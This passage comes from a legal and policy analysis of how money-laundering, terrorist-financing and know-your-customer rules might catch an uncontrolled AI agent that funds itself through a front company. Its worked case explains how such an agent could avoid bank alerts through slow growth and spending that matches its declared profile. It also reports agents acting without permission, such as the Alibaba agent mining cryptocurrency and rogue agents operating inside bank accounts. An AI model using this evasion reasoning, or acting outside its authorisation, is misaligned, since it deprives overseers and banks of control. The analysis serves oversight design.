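| EU duty to report (Article 69) | None | Yes, but the money can be lawful |
| UK duty to report (section 330) | None | Yes, specifically laundering |

### How a bank decides what is unusual

A bank can only recognise a transaction as unusual if it has some idea of what is normal for the customer, which it gets from customer due diligence. The EU regulation gives the more detailed list of what a bank should find out, where necessary, before taking on a customer: the purpose of the account, the expected amounts, the source and destination of the money, and the customer's business or occupation. The bank then monitors transactions to check that they are consistent with this information.

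American banks do much the same. According to National Law Review, they must understand the customer relationship, develop a risk profile, watch for suspicious transactions and update customer information according to risk. These steps would remain mandatory under FinCEN's November proposal.

Most of the profile starts with what customers say about themselves. Even a false answer is useful, because the customer's later conduct has to match it. A drug dealer who claims to run a small café has to keep his deposits consistent with a small café's income. The method works much less well on a customer whose answers about the business are true.

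Profiles also go out of date. The EU regulation requires a bank to update its information at least once a year for higher-risk customers and at least once every five years for everyone else. If the risk looks low, the bank can scrutinise transactions less, and it can infer an account's purpose from the transactions that pass through it. If it infers the purpose this way, the customer's own behaviour would define what is normal for them, and the bank would notice only a change.

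### An agent that does what it declared

Suppose the agent in the worked case banks through a small company. The company's front man truthfully told the bank that the business writes software, sells data and trades a little on its own account, that it expects revenue of about $6,000 a month, and that its main cost is cloud computing. Each month $6,000 comes in, $3,500 goes to the cloud provider and $2,500 stays in the account.

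The agent could go on like this for years without triggering a report. A US bank would have no reason to suspect illegal funds, because the money is lawfully earned. The payments also have an obvious business purpose and match the customer's profile, so they don't meet the test for unexplained activity or the corresponding tests for money services businesses. In the European Union, none of the conditions for an examination applies, and there are no grounds to suspect a crime. A British bank would have no reason to suspect laundering.

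Only the evasion test for US banks has some chance of applying. The duty to identify beneficial owners is in the same chapter of federal regulations as the reporting rule. If the front man falsely claimed to control the company so that a program could use its account, a prosecutor could argue that he designed the payments to evade that duty. The argument seems sound, but the bank would first need a reason to doubt him. National Law Review notes that a bank may rely on what a customer says about its owners unless it knows facts that reasonably call the information into question. Steady payments from satisfied clients would not give the bank a reason to doubt that information.

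Nor would a bank necessarily do better by looking harder, since any contracts and invoices it asked for would be genuine.

The April proposal would probably make an investigation of such an account even less likely. FinCEN (2026) presents it as a way for institutions to concentrate on higher-risk areas. They would direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. This is sensible if the aim is to catch drug cartels, but any institution would rank a software company with a few thousand dollars a month in explained income among its lowest-risk customers.

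So the objection to this view succeeds against an agent whose income is steady and whose business matches its description.

### What could break the profile

The best reply is that an agent with large ambitions must eventually grow, deal with new parties or spend its savings, and any of these could take its activity outside the profile.

Growth could be very fast. Suppose the agent spends its whole surplus on running more copies of itself, and each new copy earns as much as the old ones. Each month it can then spend on computing everything it earned the month before, so revenue grows by a factor of 6,000/3,500, or about 1.71. After three months, the income would be

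$$\$6{,}000 \times 1.71^3 \approx \$30{,}000$$

a month. There might not be enough clients for this, but an account that expected $6,000 and received $30,000 would probably set off an alert at any competent bank. In the European Union the payments could also qualify for examination as unusually large.

An alert only prompts questions, and the company could credibly answer that business is going well, since many honest software firms grow quickly and have large cloud bills. The agent could also avoid an alert by growing slowly. At 5% a month, its income would double in a little over fourteen months, and monitoring software that compares customers with their own recent activity might never detect a jump.

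Some new counterparties are harder to explain than others. If the company's clients have always paid by bank transfer and most of its income suddenly arrives from a crypto exchange, an employee would want to know why. She would probably be satisfied if she learned that clients now prefer to pay that way. She would be more suspicious if the company started sending money to individuals in countries where it had no clients or suppliers.

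This view is strongest when the agent spends its savings on something that doesn't fit the business. Suppose it has saved $30,000 after a year and sends all of it to a supplier of laboratory equipment. An American bank could easily find this unusual for a software company. If the front man had no convincing explanation, the bank would have to report the payment, even though all the money came from honest work.

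Other institutions might not report it. A money services business could reasonably find an apparent business purpose in an equipment purchase, and its rule has no test for whether the purchase suits the customer. A European bank would have to examine the payment, but would report it only if it found grounds to suspect a connection to a crime. A British bank would have no reason to think the $30,000 was criminal property.

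Even the American report might come too late. The bank has 30 days to file after it notices the payment, and filing alone doesn't stop or recover the money. The bank must also telephone law enforcement about urgent matters, but a strange purchase of lab equipment might not look urgent to someone who thinks the customer is a small software company.

An agent may not need to buy anything unusual, either. If it planned a cyberattack, it might mainly need more computing power, and its monthly cloud bill would rise from $3,500 to $6,000. The extra money would go to a supplier the company had paid every month since opening the account, and the company's file already listed cloud computing as its main cost.

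## The view that terrorist financing law shows how to reach lawful money

Terrorist financing law covers people who provide or collect money intending or knowing that it will serve terrorism, even if the money is lawful. The test is what the person intends or knows, whereas a bank that sees the agent's company send $30,000 to a laboratory supplier has to decide whether the payment is strange. Supporters of this view think legislators could write a similar law for AI agents, because they have already worked out how to pursue lawful money meant for a bad purpose.

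### From the source of the money to its purpose

Before 1999, treaties covered hijackings, hostage-taking and bombings, but none expressly covered paying for such attacks. According to the IMF, France proposed a treaty to fill this gap, with strong support from the G-8 group of large economies. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1999 as the *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*. The convention defines funds as assets of every kind, "however acquired", so the definition covers them whether the owner earned or stole them.

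Article 2 makes it an offence to unlawfully and wilfully provide or collect funds, intending or knowing that they will be used for a terrorist act. The act can be an offence under one of the treaties listed in an annex, or any other act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or pressure a government.

Suppose a dentist gives $500 of her salary to a man who has told her he is going to bomb a railway station. She commits the offence when she hands over the money, even if the police arrest him before he buys anything, because Article 2 doesn't require anyone to have used the funds. A prosecutor has to prove what she knew or intended, rather than proving, as in a laundering case, that a crime produced the money.

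That can be hard to prove when money goes to a group rather than to a particular plot. A group can spend a donation on rent and use the money it saves to buy weapons. Under FATF's Recommendation 5, countries should therefore criminalise financing a terrorist organisation or an individual terrorist for any purpose, even without a link to a specific attack. Under Recommendation 6, they should also freeze, without delay, the assets of people and groups that the UN Security Council or a government has put on a list. A bank applying this rule only needs to match the account owner's name to the list, without knowing what the owner planned.

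### The American offences

Congress put the treaty into US law in June 2002, in section 2339C of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The wording is nearly the same as the treaty's, including the phrase "however acquired". The section defines collecting funds to include raising and receiving them, so someone who gathers money for a bombing can be guilty before passing any of it on. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Hiding the source, ownership or control of such funds is a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of 10 years.

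Section 2339A is older and in some ways broader. It applies to anyone who provides "material support or resources" knowing or intending that they will be used to prepare or carry out any of a long list of crimes. Support includes money, financial services, false documents and communications equipment, but not medicine or religious materials. The listed crimes include offences involving biological weapons and the destruction of energy facilities. The section itself doesn't require a political motive, which would matter if an AI agent wanted to disable a power station for non-political reasons.

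Section 2339B of the U.S. Code, *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, focuses on the recipient. A donor commits a crime by knowingly supporting a foreign organisation on the State Department's list. He must know that the group is on the list or that it engages in terrorism, but he needn't want to help with any violence. Congress reasoned that these groups are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution helps them commit it. A bank that discovers it holds a listed group's funds must keep them and report them to the Treasury. If it knowingly fails to do so, it faces a civil penalty of $50,000 per violation or twice the amount involved, whichever is greater.

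| Rule | What takes the place of the predicate offence |
|---|---|
| 1999 Convention and section 2339C | Intent or knowledge that the money will pay for a terrorist act |
| FATF Recommendation 5 | The same, or intent or knowledge that a terrorist or terrorist group will use the money for any purpose |
| FATF Recommendation 6 | A name on a list |
| Section 2339A | Knowledge or intent that the support will be used for a listed crime |
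| Section 2339B | A listed recipient, plus knowledge of the listing or of the group's terrorism |

### Reverse money laundering

Cassella (2003), in *Reverse Money Laundering*, wanted to extend this approach well beyond terrorism. He argued that US laundering statutes mostly concern the crime that produced the money, and pointed out that the money behind the September 11 attacks may have been clean even though its purpose was deadly. Fisher (2003), in *In Rem Alternatives to Extradition for Money Laundering*, also used the term "reverse money laundering" for the unlawful movement of legitimate funds to finance "nefarious activity".

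Cassella had a precedent in section 1956(a)(2)(A), which makes it a crime to send money into or out of the United States with intent to promote a listed crime. The Congressional Research Service confirms that the source of the money is irrelevant to this offence. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived *Jury Instruction* on the offence's elements includes an optional statement that the money "could be legitimately earned income". The department's *Jury Instruction* on intent defines promoting a crime as making it easier, facilitating it or helping to bring it about.

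This offence covers payments that would look ordinary to a bank, such as the larger cloud bill that the agent's company pays while the agent prepares a cyberattack. Computer fraud is one of the crimes the statute lists, so an American who pays that bill to a provider in Dublin in order to help with the attack faces up to twenty years in prison. The same payment to a provider in Seattle wouldn't be this offence, because the money would stay in the country.

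Cassella proposed closing this gap with a domestic version of the cross-border offence. He also drew on section 1960, which covers businesses that transfer money for the public. Since 2001, the section has applied to transmitters that move funds "intended to be used to promote or support unlawful activity" (U.S. Code, 2022). According to *One-hour Money Laundering* (2008), a law journal article on the section, the unlawful activity can be any crime, whereas section 1956 covers only a fixed list of crimes. The article interprets the provision as requiring the transmitter to know about the criminal purpose. The wording is less clear, because "known to the defendant" comes before the part about criminal proceeds and may not apply to the part about purpose.

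If the company paid its Seattle provider through a payment firm whose owner knew about the attack, the owner would be guilty under section 1960. The person who sent the payment probably wouldn't be, because the U.S. Code's *Prohibition of unlicensed money transmitting businesses* defines "money transmitting" as moving funds on behalf of the public, which doesn't include moving your own company's money.

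The domestic gap is narrower than this example suggests. The Congressional Research Service lists a separate offence of using interstate facilities to promote certain crimes, and section 2339A has no border requirement. A prosecutor might also charge an attempt or a conspiracy. The main advantage of Cassella's offence would be that prosecutors could act when somebody makes a payment, before the plot develops further.

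Even so, it would do little about an agent that is only saving. The clients who pay the agent have no criminal purpose, and the $2,500 that stays in the account each month doesn't move. Section 2339C would fit an honest earner better, because "collecting" includes receiving money, but the collector must already intend or know that the money will pay for a terrorist act.

### Proliferation financing

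Proliferation financing means providing money or financial services to help someone make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It is a useful second precedent because the buyer may be an ordinary trading company that pays for valves or machine tools with income from lawful sales.

The international rules rely heavily on lists. Under FATF's Recommendation 7, countries should freeze the assets of people and companies that the Security Council has listed in connection with these weapons. Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, depends less on names. It requires states to prohibit anyone from financing attempts by non-state groups to obtain such weapons.

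The list of crimes in section 1956 of the U.S. Code includes offences involving atomic weapons, nuclear materials, sanctions and export controls, so it is already a crime to send honestly earned money abroad to promote one of these offences.

Governments also control the goods. A supplier may need an export licence for a piece of laboratory equipment whether the buyer is a university, a smuggler or an AI agent. This check doesn't depend on intent, and it could catch an agent whose bank account looked normal. But it works only if the agent needs something on the control list, and it doesn't apply to a purchase from a supplier in the same country unless that country also controls domestic sales.

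North Korea's remote IT workers are the closest match to the worked case. The US government says they take freelance and salaried coding jobs under false identities and that much of their pay goes to the North Korean state, including its weapons programmes. Their code may be good, but the authorities can pursue the money because sanctions prohibit employing them. Section 1956's list includes sanctions offences, so pay that would otherwise be ordinary income can become criminal proceeds. No similar prohibition applies to hiring a program.

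### What early critics objected to

Many people had correctly pointed out that terrorist money could have legal sources and needed different concepts. Mark Pieth, a professor of criminal law at Basel, thought FATF avoided that discussion after September 11 by calling terrorist financing a form of money laundering. In *Financing of Terrorism*, Pieth (2002) described this classification as "intellectually untenable", but he agreed that states should criminalise knowingly accepting or managing terrorist funds, and that banks should report them.

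His practical complaint was that banks had learned to look for signs that money had a criminal origin, which are of little use when the origin is legal. He expected banks to rely on official lists of names even more than they did for drug traffickers, much as they do when enforcing an embargo.

*Anti-Terrorist Finance in the United Kingdom and United States* (Donohue, 2006) reached a similar conclusion in more detail. Honest fundraising leaves no victim to call the police, and the people involved are less likely to have criminal records. An association of the largest US banks spent two years looking for transaction patterns that would reveal terrorism and concluded that it couldn't be done. The profiles that institutions developed tended to rely on ethnicity and nationality. Both works identified a problem that exists regardless of effort, though how well the controls worked in practice is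 a separate question.

Pieth also feared that money laundering would become an "empty concept" that governments could turn against any political opponent. He was alarmed that a 2001 EU definition of terrorism included causing extensive destruction to an information system, which might cover ordinary hackers. Donohue criticised the American lists because they relied on secret evidence and were not subject to outside review, which left them open to misuse by governments that wanted to silence dissent.

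A law about AI would have trouble avoiding this problem. Destroying information systems is one of the more plausible things a harmful agent might do, so a drafter would probably want to include the wording that worried Pieth.

### Building the same law for AI

A legislature that copied the terrorist financing model could make it an offence to provide, collect or move funds, however acquired, while intending or knowing that an uncontrolled agent will use them to cause serious harm. It could also create a list of known dangerous agents and require banks to freeze their money and report suspicions.

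The forbidden purpose is the easiest part to write. The Convention's general definition would be too narrow, because it requires an aim to intimidate a population or pressure a government. An agent that disabled a hospital's computers to keep its own servers running might have neither aim. A list of harms, as in section 2339A, would work better. The drafter should describe the harms as acts that would be crimes if a human committed them, because a program may not be capable of having a guilty mind.

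But the list of harms can't include "acquiring resources", which AI safety researchers treat as a warning sign, because every business acquires resources. It can't include "spending money on computers" either. An agent that earns $6,000 a month and saves $2,500 of it hasn't done anything that a sensible list would include. It may want the money without having a particular use in mind, because money is useful for almost any goal.

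It is harder to say who holds the intent, though the terrorist financing model works well for the humans involved. If an agent announces that it plans to attack a power grid and asks for donations, anyone who knowingly sends it stablecoins for the attack is in much the same position as the dentist. So is a front man who knows the plan and keeps the company's account open. A client who pays $250 for a piece of code and knows nothing about the agent has done nothing wrong.

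The worked case may involve no guilty human. A company can be liable under the Convention only if a person responsible for its management or control committed the offence in that role. The U.S. Code applies the same condition to its civil penalty of at least $10,000. A company of the kind that Bayern and LoPucki describe may have no such person.

A legislature could get around this by treating the agent's aims as the company's. An agent's instructions, messages and working notes might be better evidence of a plan than prosecutors usually get from a human, if investigators could obtain them. FATF's standard already lets courts infer intent from objective facts. This would help with an agent that has a plan and hasn't told anyone, but not with one that has no plan yet, because even complete logs would contain no intent to infer.

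A list avoids the need to prove intent, but the authorities have to know about an agent before they can list it. Donohue notes that the United States kept a list of designated terrorists from 1995 but did not add Osama bin Laden until 1998. By then he was giving interviews and issuing public threats. An agent doing honest freelance work gives the authorities much less information to act on.

Once officials find a dangerous agent, they have to decide what to put on the list. *The Merging of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financial Enforcement Regimes* (Zagaris, 2004) describes the order of 24 September 2001 that froze the US assets of 27 entities, including organisations, individual leaders, non-profits and a front company. Each had a name that a bank could look up. But an agent could open a new wallet or form a new company for $70. If it had copied itself, officials would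 also have to decide whether a copy with its own wallet and clients was the same agent. Section 2339B of the U.S. Code draws a comparable line for human sympathisers, and doesn't treat people who act "entirely independently" of a group as working under its direction.

The United States has tried once to put software on a sanctions list. In 2022 the Treasury listed Tornado Cash, a service that mixes crypto payments to make them harder to trace, including the addresses of the programs that ran it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, that programs nobody could own or change were not "property" that the Treasury could block. The Treasury removed the listing the following year. An AI agent's account balance is much more like ordinary property than those programs, so the ruling might not protect it. But the ruling suggests that Congress would have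 to explicitly authorize the listing of software.

The duty on banks depends on the other parts of the model. A bank can freeze the account of a listed agent. It can also report an agent's payment if there are signs of a forbidden purpose, which European banks will have to do for crimes in general from 2027. If the agent isn't listed and shows no sign of such a purpose, the bank has no grounds to do either. The terrorist financing model would therefore have a real effect on people who knowingly fund a dangerous agent, but it would do almost nothing about an agent that quietly funds itself.

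### An offence based on status

Recommendation 5 suggests how the law could reach an AI's lawful earnings. Legislators found it difficult to link donations to particular attacks, so they made it a crime to fund certain recipients for any purpose. A legislature could similarly prohibit an arrangement in which an AI controls funds and no identified person is responsible for it, whatever the money is for.

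The prosecutor would have to prove that software controlled the money and that nobody had accepted responsibility for it, but not that there was a harmful plan. He could charge anyone who knowingly created or maintained the arrangement, such as a developer who released an agent with its own wallet and then abandoned it, or a front man who falsely claimed to be in charge. The offence would apply to the agent in the worked case from its first month, when it had only $2,500.

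Section 1960 contains a fairly close precedent. Besides its provision on criminal purposes, it punishes anyone who knowingly runs a money transmitting business without a required state licence, "whether or not the defendant knew" that he needed one, in the words of the U.S. Code. The customers' money can be lawful. *One-hour Money Laundering* explains that this is a regulatory offence, and that the government needn't prove the defendant knew he was breaking the law.

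If the developer had died or vanished, there might be nobody left to charge, but the authorities could still bring a forfeiture case against the money itself. Fisher recommends this for ordinary laundering, where the person in charge is often out of reach and seizing the funds does more damage than arresting a subordinate. Forfeiture would suit an uncontrolled agent even better, because a court can't imprison a program.

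A status offence might also make the ordinary laundering rules apply again. If Congress made the offence a felony and added it to section 1956's list, a prosecutor could argue that money the agent held in violation of the new statute was "retained" through unlawful activity and was therefore proceeds. The defence would reply that the money came from writing code. The outcome would probably depend on how Congress worded the offence, so a careful drafter would settle the question in the text.

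The main drawback is that the offence would cover harmless agents, such as one that keeps selling a weather feed after its operator has lost interest. A grace period and a light penalty for people who come forward would help. The law would also have to define what it means to answer for an agent. Otherwise one poorly paid person could sign for ten thousand agents without knowing what any of them did.

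The history of confiscation is another reason for caution. Pieth points out that absolutist rulers in eighteenth-century Europe confiscated property to weaken their opponents, so reformers of the time worked hard to abolish the practice. Governments revived confiscation in the 1970s to take the profits of crime, and later began to treat all money controlled by organised criminals as dangerous, even money obtained legally. A status offence for AI would extend this treatment to the money of agents that may never have hurt anyone.

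### The case for letting AIs own money

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose nearly the opposite. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that the law should let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can, for the sake of human safety rather than the welfare of AIs.

They start from a future in which some AIs are about as capable as humans and have goals that humans don't share. Each side would be safer if it disabled the other first, so both have a reason to attack even though a conflict would be very damaging. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the AI's payoffs in an invented example, and the humans' payoffs mirror them.

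| AI's choice | Humans hold back | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the humans do, the AI gets one point more by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think that trade could change this. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 0.2 points a year to the AI, and it values each year's trade at 90% of the year before. If both sides hold back, the AI now gets

$$3 + \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.9} = 5$$

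which beats the 4 it would get by attacking. Trade is possible only if the AI can keep what it earns and enforce its contracts, which is why they focus on economic rights. A rule against cruelty to AIs, like those that protect animals, would do little to change the payoffs.

The rules in this section all treat an AI's money as a threat, whereas Salib and Goldstein see it as something the AI would be afraid to lose. If they are right, a status offence could make things worse, because an AI that would lose its savings as soon as anyone noticed them has less reason to stay peaceful and more reason to hide.

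Applying this to the worked case has three problems. First, trade makes peace stable only if each side expects the other to hold back. In the example, an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking first, scoring 1 point instead of 0. Second, an agent that has saved $30,000 has more to lose than one with nothing, but it can also buy more computing power, which might raise the payoff from attacking above 4. Third, the argument concerns AIs capable enough to threaten humanity, and an agent that clears $2,500 a month from freelance coding is far less capable than that.

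The two proposals could be combined. A client can't sue an AI for breach of contract unless he can find it and it has assets that a court can reach, so a system of economic rights would need some kind of register. A legislature could let registered AIs hold property in their own names, and apply the status offence only to agents that had neither a registration nor a responsible person.

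## The view that checks should attach to the agent and its account

A register of AIs would be useful only if somebody consulted it when money moved. Banks already collect similar information from new customers, asking who they are and, for a company, who controls it. On this view, they should ask the same about an AI agent, because its money is lawfully earned and closer scrutiny of the money would find nothing wrong.

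The case for this view is stronger than it may seem. The agent in the worked case may never commit a crime, make a payment that its bank can't explain or plan to do harm. But it differs from an honest software firm from the day it opens its account, because nobody directs it or answers for it. A bank can ask who is responsible for the agent before the first $250 arrives, without suspecting anything, and genuine invoices don't show this. Owners of authorised agents can easily answer by giving their names.

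Banks do have to ask. It is less clear how much the answers are worth.

### Identifying a person

Section 1020.220 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires US banks to run a customer identification programme. When a freelance programmer wants to open an account, the bank first collects her name, date of birth, address and an identification number. This number is normally a taxpayer number for an American and may be a passport number for a foreigner.

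The bank then has to verify enough of this to reasonably believe it knows who she is. It can look at an unexpired identity document with a photograph, compare her details with a credit bureau's records or a public database, or do both. It also screens her name against sanctions lists. If it can't verify her identity, its written procedures must cover when to refuse the account, close one it has already opened, and file a suspicious activity report. It keeps her details for five years after she closes the account.

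After that, the bank mostly relies on passwords and one-time codes to tell that she is the one using the account. So it has identified its customer, but not necessarily whoever operates the account from day to day. For most of banking history, the operator was usually the customer or her employee.

### Identifying a company

A company gives the bank its name, business address and taxpayer number, and the bank verifies that the company exists, for example from its articles of incorporation or a business licence. To get a taxpayer number, the company must name a "responsible party" to the US tax authority, and for a private company this has to be a human being.

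The bank then asks for the name of every individual who owns at least 25% of the company, so there can be at most four. It also needs the name of one individual with significant responsibility for running the company, such as a chief executive. The bank verifies these people much as it would verify the programmer.

This second requirement matters a lot for the companies that Bayern and LoPucki describe, in which two LLCs own each other and software runs both. No human owns 25% of either, so the company could truthfully leave the list of owners blank. But it must also name a person who runs it, and no such person exists, so it couldn't complete the application truthfully. This is probably the closest US banking rules come to requiring banks to find out whether an AI is in charge.

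The duty on banks matters more now that most American companies don't have to report their owners to the government. For many of them, the bank's file is one of the few records of which human is in control. Dropping the repeat checks, as FinCEN proposed in November, seems harmless for a café but is a bit riskier for agents, because a company can pass from human to software control without changing its name, owners or business. If a developer sets up a company honestly and later loses interest, leaving an agent in control, the bank's file will be wrong even though he filled in the form correctly.

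### Why the AI can't be the customer

Federal rules define a customer as a "person" who opens an account. That term includes individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts and anything else the law recognises as a legal personality, but no American law recognises a computer program as one.

A few states have explicitly ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising AI personhood. Under these laws an AI can't be the named customer, but on their face they don't stop a company from letting software make all its decisions. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or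 officers.

If a legislature adopted Salib and Goldstein's proposal, an AI with property and contract rights would be a legal personality and would easily meet the federal definition. Regulators would then have to decide what a bank should accept as proof of the AI's identity.

For now, software has to act through somebody else's legal identity. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, notes that an agent can't become a counterparty in traditional finance without account opening, identity and money-laundering checks, and an agreement on who is liable for what it does. Gong expects agents to take over more operational work while legal responsibility stays with a human or an institution.

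### Know Your Agent

A bank learns from ordinary identification whose account it is. Gong points out that several agents may work through one account, and one agent may work for several people. A firm that wants to know what happened must therefore establish which agent acted, for whom, and with what permission. Gong proposes five checks, called "Know Your Agent" after the banking term "know your customer". The last column shows how they apply to the worked case, in which the agent banks through a small company.

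| Check | What the firm asks | The uncontrolled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | What is the agent's lasting identifier, who operates it, and which legal person stands behind it? | A company stands behind it, but no human operates it |
| Capability | What can it do, and with which model and tools? | It could answer honestly: coding, trading and data sales |
| Authority | Which accounts and keys may it use, and up to what limits? | It has the access, but nobody now sets the limits |
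| Provenance | What links each action to an instruction, a model version and a source of data? | Its records lead back to its own plans |
| Recourse | Who can pause it, cancel its permissions or put things right? | Perhaps only its bank or cloud provider |

Gong's main point is that being able to do something is different from having the authority to do it. An agent that knows a password can make a payment even if nobody has authorized it to. This distinction is helpful because the uncontrolled agent does well on capability, which is what its clients care about, and badly on almost everything else.

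Gong also wants the checks to continue after the first day, because an agent can change its model, tools or suppliers. A small payment to an approved data supplier could go through automatically. An unfamiliar counterparty, an unusual amount or a change in the agent's permissions would go to a human, and a severe anomaly would suspend the agent.

Provenance would be the hardest of the five to implement. A bank would need a record linking the owner's instruction to the payment, and the payment to whatever the agent bought. Gong calls this an "evidence envelope" and concedes that no common format exists yet.

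Gong proposes a design but reports no trial of it. The design also suits firms whose agents have cooperative owners, since someone has to supply the answers. Voluntary registers of agents have started poorly. Gong cites a study by Xiong and colleagues, which found that many registrations under ERC-8004, a draft standard for listing agents on the Ethereum blockchain, were placeholders with no active agent.

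### Visa's agent wallet

Visa has built part of the identity and authority checks. It also uses the phrase "Know Your Agent", which in Visa's *Security and Trust* refers to vetting its AI partners. In PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*, a Visa executive used the phrase in a sense closer to Gong's, describing a "root of trust" that links an authenticated consumer or business to an agent and to the limits on what the agent may do.

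On 22 November 2026 Visa's crypto unit announced a new version of Visa CLI, an experimental wallet that lets agents earn a dollar stablecoin called OUSD from paid tasks. Approved US users can verify an agent with a Visa card and list it in Visa's Agent Directory, according to The Block's *Visa launches experimental AI agent wallet for eligible US users* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins*, explains how the verification works:

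1. The cardholder enters her card details. A separate vault handles them and gives Visa a token in place of the card number.
2. Her bank sends her a one-time code, which she enters to show that the card is hers.
3. Visa adds the agent's public signing key to its directory.

The agent's side keeps a private key, which is a long secret number, and Visa publishes the matching public key. The agent uses the private key to compute a signature from each request it sends. Visa's *trusted agent protocol specifications* tell merchants to reconstruct the text that the agent should have signed and then test the signature with the public key. The test fails if someone has altered the request or used a different key.

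A successful test shows that the request came from software that holds a registered key. Whoever registered the key had the card details and could receive the bank's code. Because the bank had to identify its cardholder, the registration links the key to a named person. A merchant dealing with an anonymous crypto wallet has no comparable link.

The check proves much less about who is in control. According to Faisal, Visa states that the check isn't a know-your-customer, business or sanctions check and doesn't establish the quality of the agent's work. iProUP's *Visa prueba ahora una cartera para verificar agentes de IA* similarly reports that Visa avoided presenting the check as a universal certification of identity. A valid signature also doesn't show that the cardholder knows what the agent is doing today, since she might have registered it months ago and forgotten about it.

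The wallet's default settings are probably a better safeguard against that than the card check. According to CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD*, an agent asks its owner before every payment and can't raise its own spending limit. Only the owner can add or withdraw money. With these settings, an agent whose owner had disappeared could still earn but couldn't spend from the wallet, even to pay its $3,500 cloud bill.

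Visa also limits each card to 25 agents, which is a crude answer to the problem of one poorly paid person signing for ten thousand of them.

We can learn little about agents in general from the wallet so far. Access is by invitation, and Visa excludes prepaid, corporate and JPMorgan Chase cards. Tasks on Taskmarket, the first marketplace to join, paid 10 to 50 OUSD each when The Block looked. The directory lists only agents whose owners wanted to register. An uncontrolled agent that never applied would be missing from it, along with millions of harmless programs.

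### Banks that refuse outside agents

While Visa was preparing to register agents, major US banks were blocking third-party AI agents from operating inside customer accounts and making transactions. Reuters reported this on 22 October 2026, citing two people familiar with the situation. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* attributes to Axios the more alarming claim that some agents had tried to do things their users hadn't asked for. Neither Reuters nor Axios confirmed that any customer had lost money.

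Some customers have given agents their usernames and passwords. Banks typically flag and block the resulting transactions, according to an industry source in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), but they can't call a transaction unauthorised if the customer shared the password. A bank that has identified the customer still doesn't know who or what is operating the account.

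The banks' policies differ. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said letting in just any outside agent was "just too risky". Morgan Stanley has blocked third-party agents, although it hasn't seen a rogue one. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, but customers can share some account information through approved providers. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to give authorisation before any money leaves an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

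Charles Schwab, a large brokerage, is the only firm with public numbers on blocked agents. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, put blocked attempts by the major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. That number is tiny for a firm with tens of millions of accounts. Wurster thinks it is low because few people use agents this way. Schwab may also recognise only some of them, because software that logs in with a customer's own password may be hard to tell from the customer.

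Blocking could be an obstacle for the agent in the worked case. If its bank noticed a program operating the company's account, it could cut off access without asking where the money came from. But the block applies to software the bank hasn't approved, which includes many assistants that people knowingly use. A business bank also can't refuse all software, because honest companies automate their payments. It therefore needs something like Gong's authority check to know which programs it has approved and for whom.

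### Arizona's investigation

On 18 November 2026 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". NDTV notes that the investigation may not lead to charges. Mayes did not name the other companies or the banks. Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) adds that nobody had specified what the agents did inside the banks or reported any affected customers.

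The allegation is about agents getting into banks, not agents earning money honestly. If an agent broke into a bank and took money, that would be a predicate offence, and the ordinary laundering rules could apply. The case is more relevant to who answers for an agent. Mayes is looking at the companies behind the technology, which a prosecutor can identify even if no customer admits to running the agent.

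California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI two days earlier over cyberattacks by its agents. According to Infobae, his complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests but publicly reported only 27 incidents. OpenAI has said the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every large AI laboratory has identified.

### An agent with a known owner

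The Alibaba mining incident poses a difficulty for the view that identifying the owner is enough. According to a paper on the AI agent ROME, Alibaba-affiliated researchers were training the agent when it began mining cryptocurrency on their processors.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations coming from the training servers. The researchers at first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. They found the cause by matching the times of the alerts with records of the agent's actions.

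No bank had a chance to notice the mining, since it uses computing power and doesn't need a bank account. Better identification wouldn't have helped either, because the researchers already knew whose agent it was, where it ran and who could switch it off. It would therefore have passed Gong's identity and recourse checks, even though the researchers didn't know what it was doing. An agent with a known owner can still act without permission, and in this case the people running the computers were best placed to see it.

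That suggests putting some of the checks on the cloud account, which the agent in the worked case can't run without. Cloud providers are not reporting institutions under FATF's standards, but the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American providers verify their foreign customers' identities. A provider could ask who is responsible for a machine, as a bank asks about an account, and can also see some of the machine's network traffic.

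### A willing human

A person can open a bank account in his own name for an agent to use. He passes every identity check because his documents are real, and the bank records him as the person in charge. Sharman's experiments suggest that a front man's identity is also the main thing an anonymous company needs to get a bank account.

People do accept this kind of work. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to 102 months in prison for helping North Korean IT workers pose as Americans. According to the Justice Department, the scheme reached more than 300 companies. Many of them had run identity checks, which the workers passed by using the identities of real Americans.

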